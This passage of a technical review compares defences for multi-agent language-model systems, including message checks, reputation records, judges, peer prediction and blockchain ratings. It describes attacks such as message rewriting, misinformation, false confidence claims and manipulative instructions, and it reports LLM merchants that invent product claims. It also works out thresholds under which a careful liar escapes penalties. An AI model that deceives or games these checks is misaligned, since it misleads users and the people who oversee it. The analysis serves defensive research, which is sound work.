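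2. Six small statistical models turn these 32 numbers into six probabilities, one for each fault.
3. If any probability passes its threshold, the system withholds the message. When the factual score is doubtful, Gemini 2.0 Flash first checks the claim with a web search.
4. The system adds the scores and flags to the sender's record. If it flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 questions, it removes the agent.

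The message check works from the first question, and the record takes over once there is enough evidence. Detecting factual errors required the web search because attention alone did not identify them reliably. On the training collection, the factual threshold flagged 33% of messages that had no factual fault.

He and colleagues tested this on four datasets, with agents in chains, trees and complete networks. The system caught 77–90% of malicious messages. In groups without an attacker, it also flagged 7–10% of messages on questions that the group answered correctly. Using the record, the system removed every malicious agent and, in the runs without an attack, no honest ones.

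Probability explains how an imperfect message check can lead to a perfect record. Suppose that each agent sends one message per question and that an honest message has a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. The chance of at least 17 flags in 20 messages is then less than one in ten trillion. An attacker whose messages each have a 77% chance of being flagged has a 29% chance of reaching 17 in any particular set of 20. But the system recounts the flags over the latest 20 questions after each new question, so it will almost certainly catch this attacker within a few hundred questions.

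The record averages out the message check's mistakes only if they are independent. If an honest agent always writes in a confusing style, the check could flag nearly every message it sends, and the record would then reinforce the mistake. Because the record contains only the check's own verdicts, it has no information that could correct them.

The record's practical value also depended on the attack. One attack tried to make the group refuse its task by rewriting an agent's messages on their way to the others. On physics questions in a complete network, the group refused 94.6% of the time without a defence, 23.5% with the message check, and 1.4% once the record could also remove agents. The other three attacks tried to cause wrong answers, and the message check accounted for nearly all of the improvement against them. In the same network, an attack that spread misinformation caused an error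 rate of 63.9% without a defence. The message check lowered it to 46.8%, and adding the record lowered it only to 46.4%. Little further improvement was possible, since the error rate was 42.6% with the defence and no attack.

The message-rewriting attack also shows that a system relying on a record can penalize the wrong party. The system removed an agent that had written honest messages, which someone else had then changed. This stopped the attack but lost a good agent. Signed messages, like those in Laws and colleagues' protocol, would have revealed the change.

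The message check took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for asking GPT-4o to rate the same six faults. Llama could also read messages from agents that ran on GPT-4o, and it caught 79–89% of the malicious ones, so the system doesn't need access to the agents' own models. He and colleagues put the loss of accuracy when nobody was attacking below 2%, but their results show errors rising by 2.2 percentage points on average and by 4.1 in the worst case.

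### How MiniRep adjusts an agent's weight

In He and colleagues' system, an agent's record doesn't affect how much its messages count until the agent is removed. Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, comes closer to using the record as a starting weight. It gives every agent a weight based on its record, then adjusts that weight for each new answer before the vote.

They use a geometry problem to show why an agent's record should be combined with a check of its current message. Ten agents have to find the centre of the circle $x^2 - 6x + y^2 + 2y = 9$. Completing the square gives $(x-3)^2 + (y+1)^2 = 19$, so the centre is $(3,-1)$. Seven agents give this answer, but three malicious agents with excellent records answer $(3,1)$. If each honest agent has a weight of 0.3 and each malicious agent has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 2.1.

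MiniRep deals with this in three modules. The first, the Response Analyzer, estimates the quality of each current answer without seeing the correct one. It combines two numbers:

$$s = p + \omega\,(v - p).$$

Here $p$ measures how well the other answers support this one, and $v$ is the probability that the answer is correct according to a verifier, a small language model (1.5 billion parameters). The verifier's weight $\omega$ is normally 0.75, so the verifier has most of the influence. The weight drops to about 0.64 if the other answers strongly support an answer that the verifier rates lower. For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $v = 0.3$, the combined score is 0.52 instead of 0.45. The quality $q$ is this score adjusted for whether the answer follows the required format.

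The check is therefore partly a vote itself. If only one agent finds the right answer, that agent has a low $p$ and depends on the verifier to recognise the answer as correct.

A second small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as an instruction to ignore the task or a false claim that everyone agrees. The analyzer blocks suspicious answers, but no more than three in a group of ten. This limit equals the number of attackers in the experiments, but a real user wouldn't know how many attackers there are.

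The second module, the Reputation-Aware Aggregator, changes the weight that comes from the record:

$$\tilde{w} = w^{\text{hist}} \cdot \exp\big(3(q - q^{\text{med}}) - 8r\big)\cdot m.$$

Here $w^{\text{hist}}$ is the weight from the record and $q^{\text{med}}$ is the median quality of the current answers. The risk $r$ combines the current signs of manipulation with earlier ones. The factor $m$ is normally 1 but falls to 0.01 if the analyzer blocks the answer.

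In the circle problem, suppose the three wrong answers have a quality 0.5 below the median and a risk of 0.1, while the honest answers are at the median with no risk. Each malicious agent's weight falls from 1 to $e^{-2.3}$, or about 0.1, and the right answer wins by 2.1 to 0.3. If the analyzer also blocks the wrong answers, $r$ is at least 0.9 and each weight falls to about two millionths. A bad current message can therefore remove nearly all of an agent's weight, even if the agent has a perfect record.

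The aggregator also limits agents that share an underlying model. As Yang, Xu and colleagues point out, shared models, information or sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If a group $G$ of $m_G$ such agents has a combined weight $M_G$, and its strongest member has weight $p_G$, the group's total can be at most

$$\min\Big\{M_G,\; p_G\big[1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m_G} - 1)\big]\Big\}.$$

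Three equal copies together count as 1.11 agents instead of three. This limit makes it harder to win a vote by adding copies of one model. But the system has to know which model each agent runs on, for example from a trusted registry. Attackers on three different models would avoid the limit, and it also applies to honest copies of the best model.

The aggregator then chooses seven of the ten agents, if possible from at least three different models and with no more than three from any one model. It reapplies the quality adjustment and the limit within this group, then combines the seven answers.

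The third module, the State Updater, runs only after the group's answer is final. It keeps three kinds of information:

- Long-term quality is an average over all the agent's valid answers. It starts at 0.30, and that starting value counts as much as twelve answers, so a newcomer needs time to build a good record.
- Recent quality reacts faster to bad answers than to good ones. It moves 30% of the way towards a worse answer but only 8% of the way towards a better one.
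- Risk records suspicious behaviour. If the analyzer blocks a readable answer as suspicious, the agent has almost no weight for at least the next three tasks. The recorded risk starts to fall faster once the agent has given several good answers in a row.

Suppose an agent's recent quality is 0.8 and it gives an answer with a quality of 0.2. Its recent quality drops to 0.62, and it then needs 13 answers with a quality of 0.9 to get back to 0.8. After a hundred earlier answers, the same bad answer would lower its long-term quality by only about 0.005. Keeping both numbers lets MiniRep react quickly to a bad answer while preserving the agent's long-term record. The designers chose the exact rates rather than deriving them from a theory.

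### MiniRep's results

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep in the same experiments as beta reputation, EigenTrust and TrueSkill, with three malicious agents among ten. They used 100 tasks from each dataset and tested every combination of four mixtures of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents were malicious, and seven attacks, for 112 attack conditions. The table compares MiniRep with the best of the seven baselines, chosen separately for each column. On GoEmotions, the emotion-recognition dataset, accuracy requires the exact set of emotions, while F1 gives partial credit. If the right set is admiration and gratitude, answering only gratitude scores zero for accuracy and 2/3 for F1.

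| Measure | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attack | MiniRep, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, accuracy | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep's only clear success is on MATH, where it beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 conditions. These conditions all used the same 100 problems, so they are far from 112 independent tests. On HumanEval Pro, the result under attack is close to a tie, and on GoEmotions, MiniRep has a lower F1 with or without an attack.

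Even on MATH, most of MiniRep's advantage doesn't seem to come from resisting attackers. It led by 7.50 points without an attack and by 7.58 points with one. Its accuracy fell by 4.80 points under attack, while that of beta reputation, the best baseline in that condition, fell by only 0.88. The attacks also turned a right answer into a wrong one more often with MiniRep, on 8.9% of the attacked tasks compared with 5.8% for beta reputation. MiniRep seems to keep its lead under attack because it is generally better at picking good answers from the group.

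The verifier probably explains much of this. On MATH, it gave low ratings to about 98% of the malicious answers, but also to 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong. The rule for blocking suspicious answers caught only about 35% of the malicious ones, so MiniRep mostly detected bad mathematics rather than malicious behaviour.

MiniRep's advantage also depended on how strong the agents were. With seven strong and three weak agents, it averaged 76.57% on MATH under attack, compared with 65.75% for the best baseline. Better weights can't help much when few agents know the answer, and when all ten ran on weaker models, MiniRep scored 35.71%, slightly below beta reputation's 36.04%.

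The agents didn't debate, so Zhang and colleagues could store each agent's first answer and replay it for every method. The comparison is fair because every method works with the same answers, but it doesn't test the main danger in the square-root example, which is persuasion before the vote. MiniRep changes only how the group combines its final answers. If most agents have already accepted a convincing mistake, their agreement would raise the mistake's quality score, and MiniRep would depend on the verifier to reject it.

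Zhang and colleagues also compared whole systems, so their results don't show which part produced the gain. The reputation baselines received the verifier's ratings too, but only after each task, too late to affect the current answer. This suggests that checking answers before the vote was important. However, MiniRep also differed from the baselines in its limit on shared models, its selection of seven agents and its memory of risk, and on GoEmotions it used a different rule for combining answers. The experiments didn't include a version with equal starting weights and the same verifier, which would show whether the record adds anything to the check.

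## Where the feedback behind a score comes from

MiniRep's record consists of its own analyzer's quality scores, so the record can only be as good as the analyzer. Every record-based defence has a similar problem. A record is supposed to protect a group without anyone checking each argument, but every entry is a verdict on an earlier answer. If that verdict came from a content check, the defence still needs the kind of check it was meant to avoid.

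Supporters of records and supporters of content checks therefore disagree about whether good verdicts are available from somewhere cheaper.

### Known answers and tests

The most reliable verdicts come from questions whose answers the owner already knows, such as Abedini and colleagues' warm-up questions. Comparing an answer with a known number is easy. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, GPT-5 was given the correct answer and judged whether a model's answer matched it. Its verdicts matched those of a fixed rule on 99.31% of the 70,431 answers that the rule could also grade.

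Written answers are harder to compare. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave an automated judge the official answers to legal questions, and the judge agreed with human graders in 88.3% of cases. In 0.9% of cases it accepted an answer that the humans rejected, and in 10.8% it rejected one that they accepted, often because the answer left out some detail. It therefore rejected 15% of all the answers the humans considered correct.

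The known answer may also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that models marking physics questions followed a false solution when given one, and marked less accurately than with no solution. They still ranked the answers fairly well, with the rank correlation between Gemini's marks and human marks falling only from 0.85 to 0.74. A reputation system could still use such marks, since it mainly needs to rank agents.

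The best way to judge code is to run it. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' HumanEval experiment, GPT-4o mini approved broken programs even though it had received a reference solution and the test functions. This failure looks avoidable, because running the tests, which is how HumanEval normally grades programs, would have given the right verdict with almost no computation.

Few subjects have such a test. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a checker: its approvals must track the truth, checking must take far less work than producing an answer, and a model trained to fool it must fail. According to the paper, such checkers exist only in formal subjects, in the form of proofs, running programs and the rules of games. In other subjects, known answers can cover only a sample of the questions, because an owner who knew every answer wouldn't need the agents.

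### What a weak judge does to the scores

When no answer or test is available, designers usually use a judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 as the judge for a team of Qwen agents on GSM8K.

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 54% as a result. The team had scored 75.5%, so its accuracy dropped to about 35% if the fall is relative, or about 22% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the team did far worse with a bad judge than with no credibility scores, when it reached 65%.

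The small judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five, and the agents' credibility fluctuated instead of separating the honest ones from the attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in dividing responsibility among the agents. Their explanation is plausible because the judge had a reference solution to help it grade the group's answer, which makes grading errors a less likely cause.

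A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but they may all be in the same direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give too much credit to wrong answers. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using several judges. Averaging their scores would help with random errors, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share.

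### Why the judge shouldn't simply answer

Ebrahimi and colleagues criticize an earlier system for using a stronger model to verify the agents' final answers, since a judge good enough to grade the answers could answer the questions itself. They concede that the same objection applies to their own system, because a judge capable of grading HumanEval properly might do better on the task by itself.

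One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, it is easier to multiply 6.5 by itself than to find the square root of 42.25. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models could perform nearly as well as stronger ones when the same verifier chose among their answers. This suggests that a team of cheap agents could do well with one good verifier. But the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both the answering model and the verifier, and a larger verifier sometimes didn't help, for example when the answers came from strong models.

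The reply is weaker for factual questions. Recognising the right winner of a chess tournament takes much the same knowledge as naming the winner. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models checked facts better than they produced them, but only when they had seen the facts to a certain extent in training. It also cites one study that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and another that found models were better at producing than at checking on a different kind of task.

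The judge also doesn't have to grade everything. Suppose a call to an agent costs 1 unit and a call to the judge costs 10. Having the judge answer 100 questions by itself would cost 1,000 units. Having five agents answer each question once would cost 500, and grading a random fifth of the questions, as Abedini and colleagues do, would add 200, for a total of 700. Ebrahimi and colleagues' scheme calls the judge twice in every round, so the judge calls would cost at least 2,000 units, which is more than having the judge answer every question itself.

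Perhaps the best reply is that a record averages many verdicts, as it did in the system built by He and colleagues. Suppose a judge is right only 70% of the time, whichever agent it grades, which makes it a poor guide to any single answer. It would approve 66% of the answers from an agent with 90% accuracy and 50% of those from one with 50% accuracy. After 200 graded questions each, the expected totals are 132 and 100 approvals, so the record would almost certainly rank the agents correctly.

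Averaging works much worse if the judge is too generous. If the judge approved every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones, the two agents would have approval rates of 99% and 95%, so their votes would count almost equally. Averaging fails completely against an agent that has learned to write answers this particular judge approves, because the judge then makes the same mistake every time.

Verdicts can also arrive late. For example, a traveller discovers that a flight is on the wrong day, or a program crashes a week after release. A record can use this evidence, which arrives too late for a check on the message. So a record can do without a content check if someone eventually discovers the errors and can trace them to the right agent.

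### Agreement with the other agents

Some systems reward agreement instead of using a judge. Wu and colleagues' defence gives an agent +1 in the last round if its answer matches the group's, and MiniRep gives partial weight to the support an answer receives from other answers. This adds almost no overhead, but once an attacker has persuaded most of the group, it puts the agents that are still right at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that older reputation systems depend on honest behaviour eventually leading to visibly good outcomes, whereas a misled debate can produce a wrong outcome that looks reasonable.

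Peer prediction is a cleverer way to use other agents' answers. It pays an agent for giving information that helps to predict what others will say, and the economist Nolan Miller and two colleagues worked out the basic theory in 2005. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a version of it to language models. For each pair of agents, a third model, the expert $j$, estimates how likely agent $t$'s answer is before and after reading agent $s$'s answer. Agent $s$ then receives

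$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t),$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers and $P_j$ is the expert's estimated probability.

If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, agent $s$ gains about 0.92. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the agent loses about 0.69. An answer that everyone could have predicted doesn't change the estimate, so the agent gains nothing for it, whereas scoring by majority agreement would reward it.

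Miller and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, reporting honestly is each agent's best strategy if the others do the same, even when nobody learns the truth. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two weaknesses. First, what one agent knows must help predict what the others will report, or the payment can't reward honesty. Second, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and agents that all give uninformative reports may earn at least as much as honest ones. The result therefore offers little protection when several agents coordinate on a wrong answer.

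### Confidence from the sender or the receiver

An agent could also grade itself, as in CP-WBFT, a protocol that *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposed in 2025. In the simpler version, each agent states its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. Because the protocol averages the confidences instead of adding them, one agent with a confidence of 1.0 beats six agents with 0.95.

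The other version reads the model's internal activations while the agent answers, instead of asking the agent for its confidence. A small statistical model, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns the activations into a confidence estimate. This is harder to fake, but the owner needs access to each agent's internals and a set of known answers.

With six faulty agents among seven in a complete network, stated confidence raised the agents' average accuracy on GSM8K from 70% to 90%. On XSTest, a set of questions about which requests are safe to answer, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%. Confidence from internal activations raised accuracy from 14% to 100% on both. The researchers used only ten questions in each test, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones badly.

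The threat was mild. Only one of the seven agents was honest, so for the starting figure to be 70%, at least half of the "malicious" ones must have been giving correct answers before any discussion. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that often got the problem right. This also explains how groups in the same paper could keep their consensus with six malicious members.

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker lies about its confidence. Their own protocol, from May 2026, ignores anything the sender claims about itself. It works as follows:

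1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores those too, using its own model.
3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring neighbours, but only those that score below its own answer. $F$ is the number of bad neighbours that the designer expects at most.
4. It writes a new answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then repeats the process.

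The attackers gave a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often the majority answer was right after six rounds in a complete network of seven agents. Each test had one attacker, except HMMT-25, which had three. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Questions | Strongest honest model | Sender's confidence | Receiver's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 43.0% | 80.0% |
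| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

On AIME, one lying agent made a group of seven wrong on every problem. A sender's self-reported confidence is useless as feedback if the sender may be malicious.

It is less clear how much the receiver's own scoring adds. The four honest agents on HMMT-25 answered every problem correctly before the discussion, so a plain vote then would have been right every time, by at least four to three. After six rounds of filtering, the same agents were right 93% of the time. The protocol also requires $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, which is 91 calls per question here, compared with seven for a plain vote.

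Lee and colleagues tested only this kind of attack, which favours a protocol that ignores stated confidence. They also acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. Having the receiver do the scoring removes the sender's chance to lie, but every agent must then judge other agents' answers, and weak agents judge them poorly.

### Ratings from peers and customers

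Ratings from others can be informative when the raters are honest. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents graded one another's answers, and their grades closely tracked the agents' accuracy on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, they tracked accuracy better than the agents' grades for themselves did. But the grades shifted when the raters could see who had written an answer, and depended on the order of the answers and each rater's strictness.

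Ratings from strangers are a harder test, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* now provides one on a large scale. It is a standard for agents from different organisations that have never dealt with each other. It keeps three public registers on a blockchain, for agents' identities, feedback from clients, and independent checks of agents' work. An early draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each client that rated it. The deployed version has neither rule, and its only restriction on raters is that an agent's registered owner and operators can't rate it.

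Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the feedback on three blockchains, about 155,000 records, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They looked for any sign that the client had used the agent, either a proof of payment or a reference to a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
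| Records without payment or task evidence | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Missing evidence doesn't prove that a review is false, since attaching it is optional. One participant in the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests that the public records may reflect only a small part of much richer activity elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents there usually accept, and only 6.2% had. The figures for coordination are less certain because they rely on reviewers having received their first funds from the same source, and many unrelated people can receive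 their first funds from the same currency exchange.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and 732 records on Base contained an agent's revenue. The register's built-in summary takes a plain average of these numbers, whatever their scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one new record of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even honest records would often be little help in judging the quality of an agent's work. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) lists "liveness" and "reachability" among the common labels, both of which describe whether the agent was online.

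Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task, fixing the scale for each label, and replacing the average with a median or something similar. These changes would make ratings harder to fake, but a paying customer may still not know whether an answer was correct. The register for independent checks was supposed to help with this, but it wasn't yet operating on any of the three blockchains when the record of ratings went into use.

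### Penalties when nobody observes the truth

A platform may still learn something from unreliable complaints if it has enough of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language-model merchants wrote product descriptions. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, which satisfied customers sometimes made by mistake.

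Their penalty, CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation $r$ by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D-\tau),$$

where $D$ is the merchant's complaint rate and $c$ sets the overall severity. The threshold $\tau$ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing. The factor $1+\lambda r$ makes the penalty larger for trusted merchants, because customers examine their claims less closely and report fewer of their lies.

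In the simulation, $\tau$ was about 0.075 and $\lambda$ about 3.6. A merchant with a complaint rate of 5% receives no penalty. At 27.5%, the rate exceeds $\tau$ by 0.2, so the penalty is $0.56c$ for a merchant with a reputation of 0.5 and $0.92c$ for one with a reputation of 1.

Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under beta reputation and 89% under CARP without the threshold. For all four models tested, CARP also had the best combined result on misled customers and honest merchants' lost sales.

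The method has a clear breaking point. Let $p_d$ be the chance that a misled customer complains, $p_f$ the chance that a satisfied one does, and $m$ the margin above $p_f$ at which the platform sets its threshold. A careful liar can avoid any penalty by keeping the share of false claims at

$$f^* = \frac{m\,p_f}{p_d - p_f}.$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $p_f = 0.05$, a lying merchant can get away with 10% false claims if 30% of misled customers complain. If only 7.5% complain, $f^*$ reaches 1 and the merchant can invent every claim. The complaints from misled customers then look like ordinary noise.

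CARP therefore works without being given the truth only because enough customers discover it for themselves. The platform also needs to know $p_f$, which it can estimate from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as roughly honest merchants are the largest group. The platform can't estimate how much less closely customers examine trusted merchants, so Yang, Wang and colleagues had to assume a value.

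The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when their prompt included a note, added after their score fell, to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With a permanent version of the note, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A malicious merchant would leave the note out. CARP could still reduce that merchant's sales, which is closer to how a reputation score protects a group of agents.

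### A score from a different kind of task

Even accurate verdicts on earlier answers may not apply to the next question. Zhang and colleagues had to rank their seven models separately for mathematics, programming and recognising emotions because the order changed with the task.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or card, for each kind of work, with each entry also stating how the result was verified. In its example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security audits that were checked only by an automated scanner. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88%, and 30 security audits at 85% as judged by human experts. A single score would rank α higher, but β ranks higher on the security audit cards because they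 exclude debugging and expert reviews count for more.

This seems sensible, but Chishti and colleagues describe a design and report no experiment. They rank the types of verification from weak to strong but don't say how many automated tests are worth one expert review, which a weighted score would need. Separate cards also contain less evidence each. A success rate of 85% in 30 audits is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 94%, while α's rate for debugging is accurate to within two or three points. Dividing security audits further, for example by programming language, would leave most cards with very little evidence.

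An agent's ERC-8004 score on one blockchain may not predict its score on another. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation. Because so much of the feedback is unsupported, this result probably reflects the ratings more than the agents' abilities.

### An experiment to settle the disagreement

Most comparisons so far give the defences different judges, or let one use the judge's verdict earlier than another. A fair test would give all of them the same judge and the same number of calls to it. Teams with unreliable and malicious members would debate several thousand questions whose answers only the experimenters knew. One defence would use each verdict only to accept or reject the current answer, another would use it only to update the agents' weights for later questions, and a third would do both. The judge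 would also answer the questions alone, with the same computing budget, and a plain vote would be the baseline.

The experimenters would repeat this with judges ranging from much weaker than the agents to much stronger, and would switch from mathematics to another subject halfway through. If the records contain nothing beyond the judge's opinions, the second defence should never beat the first. If averaging many poor verdicts works, the second defence should win when the judge is weak or can grade only one question in five, but lose some of its lead after the subject changes. If the judge alone does best whenever it is strong enough for either defence to work, Ebrahimi and colleagues were right to doubt their own system.

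## Honest agents penalised by mistake

A judge's mistakes also harm honest agents. If the judge marks a good answer wrong, a record-based defence lowers the sender's score, while a logic-based defence withholds the message. Critics of record-based defences object that the lower score reduces the agent's influence on later questions, even when its argument is correct. Critics of content checks object that a single message is weak evidence, so a defence that acts on every suspicious message will reject a lot of honest work.

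The published error rates are hard to compare, because some are per agent, some per message and some per whole task. Wrongly isolating an agent also does more harm than wrongly rejecting a message, because the system loses everything the agent would have contributed afterwards, rather than one message that the sender can often correct and send again.

### How many flagged agents are malicious

In Feng and Pan's paper, SentinelNet wrongly flagged 8–13% of the honest agents and missed 9–14% of the malicious ones, depending on the dataset. Its measured accuracy was 85.9–92.1%, although the paper's summary describes its detection of malicious agents as near-perfect and close to 100% within two debate rounds.

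The summary may refer to the blacklist after two rounds. Agents stay on the blacklist for the rest of the debate, so the share of attackers who have been blacklisted can only rise. If the detector's errors were independent between rounds and it missed 11% of attackers in each, only about 1% would escape both. But if it also flagged 10% of honest agents in each round, 19% of them would be on the blacklist after two.

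Even a fairly low false positive rate can mean that most flagged agents are honest. If a share $\pi$ of all agents is malicious, the share of flagged agents that are malicious is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose these are 10% and 11%, close to the middle of SentinelNet's ranges. In Feng and Pan's tests, three of the eight agents were malicious, so about 84% of flagged agents would be malicious. On a platform where one agent in 100 is malicious, this falls to about 8%. Out of 1,000 agents, the detector would flag about nine of the ten malicious ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones.

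A record can help, because a detector is unlikely to flag the same honest agent repeatedly by chance. At these rates, each flag multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by 0.89/0.10, or 8.9. For an agent from the platform with one attacker in 100, the probability rises to 8% after one flag, 44% after two in a row and 88% after three. These figures assume that attackers misbehave on every task and that the detector's mistakes are independent.

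### Blocking a fixed number of agents

SentinelNet blacklists the $k$ lowest scorers whether or not their replies are bad. If a group contains $m$ malicious agents and $k$ is larger than $m$, this rule blocks at least $k-m$ honest agents, however good the detector is. In a group of eight honest agents with $k=3$, it blocks three, a false positive rate of 37.5%. The published algorithm also re-ranks all agents every round. If eight equally good agents differ in score only by chance, the blacklist contains an average of 4.9 of them after two rounds and 6.0 after three.

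Feng and Pan don't state the value of $k$. Their error rates imply about 3.2 flagged agents per group of eight, which would fit $k=3$ with an occasional extra agent flagged in a later round. If this guess is right, $k$ equalled the number of attackers in the tests. A user who doesn't know how many attackers there are shouldn't expect a false positive rate as low as 8–13%.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that their detector always labels the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers. They took this setting from tests of an earlier detector, BlindGuard. The anomaly score measures how far an agent's reply is from the average of all the replies in the discussion. In a group without attackers, the detector would therefore block the three honest agents whose replies were furthest from the average.

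A minimum level of suspicion would avoid this, because the defence would block nobody if no agent reached it, but the designer has to choose the level. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off with AcMAS, a detector that compares a model's internal activations with those recorded during normal work. At its usual threshold of 0.12, AcMAS flagged 4–6% of honest agents when the agents worked in rounds. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 raised the false positive rate to 12%, while raising it to 0.16 made the detector miss 15% of compromised agents.

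Xu and colleagues also tested BlindGuard and G-Safeguard, which both try to identify suspicious agents from the text and pattern of messages. The attacks included false information written in the style of an ordinary request. G-Safeguard flagged 20–26% of honest agents and BlindGuard 30–35%. When the agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, the rates rose to 45–50% for G-Safeguard and 52–56% for BlindGuard. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the detectors having been trained on synchronised rounds, where messages follow a more regular pattern. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain.

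### How a stricter penalty affects honest agents

DynaTrust uses a threshold instead of a quota, and isolates an agent when its trust falls below 0.3. One unsafe verdict counts as much as $\Psi$ safe ones. If the audit flags a share $f$ of an agent's messages, then over many messages its trust approaches

$$T = \frac{1-f}{(1-f) + \Psi f}.$$

This is below 0.3 when

$$f > \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,\Psi}.$$

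The penalty $\Psi$ also determines how long an agent takes to recover from a mistake. At a trust of 0.9, safe verdicts have nine times the total weight of unsafe ones, so the agent needs $9\Psi$ safe messages to return to 0.9 after one more flag.

| Penalty factor $\Psi$ | Flag rate that leads to isolation | Safe messages needed to return to 0.9 after one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 9 |
| 5 | 32% | 45 |
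| 10 | 19% | 90 |
| 20 | 10% | 180 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 450 |

Li and colleagues say only that $\Psi$ is much greater than 1. With $\Psi = 10$, an attacker can stay in the group indefinitely if the audit flags fewer than 19% of its messages. Raising $\Psi$ to 50 lowers this limit to 4.5%, but the same limit applies to honest agents, so DynaTrust will eventually isolate an honest agent if the audit flags 5% of its messages.

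Newcomers are at greater risk than the long-run limit suggests. Suppose an agent starts with one safe verdict and no unsafe ones, which gives it a trust of 1, and that $\Psi = 10$. One mistaken flag on any of its first four messages would then isolate it. If the audit wrongly flags 10% of honest messages, this will happen to 34% of honest newcomers, even though 10% is well below the long-run limit of 19%. A designer could prevent this by starting each agent with more safe verdicts, but attackers would also start with them.

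In Li and colleagues' tests, DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 15.3% for the version that isolated an agent after one failed check. The tests with parts of the system removed give better evidence of the value of a record. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, the jury alone flagged about 15% of harmless tasks, the full system without trust updates flagged 6.6%, and the complete system flagged 2.4%. The complete system also blocked the most attacks, so its low false positive rate didn't come from letting more attacks through.

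It is less clear why the record helped, but it may have done so by giving unreliable jurors less weight. A good record can't directly protect an honest sender, because the formula for the jury's verdict includes the jurors' trust but not the sender's. Li and colleagues count flagged tasks rather than isolated agents, so their results don't show how many honest agents were isolated.

### What content checks wrongly reject

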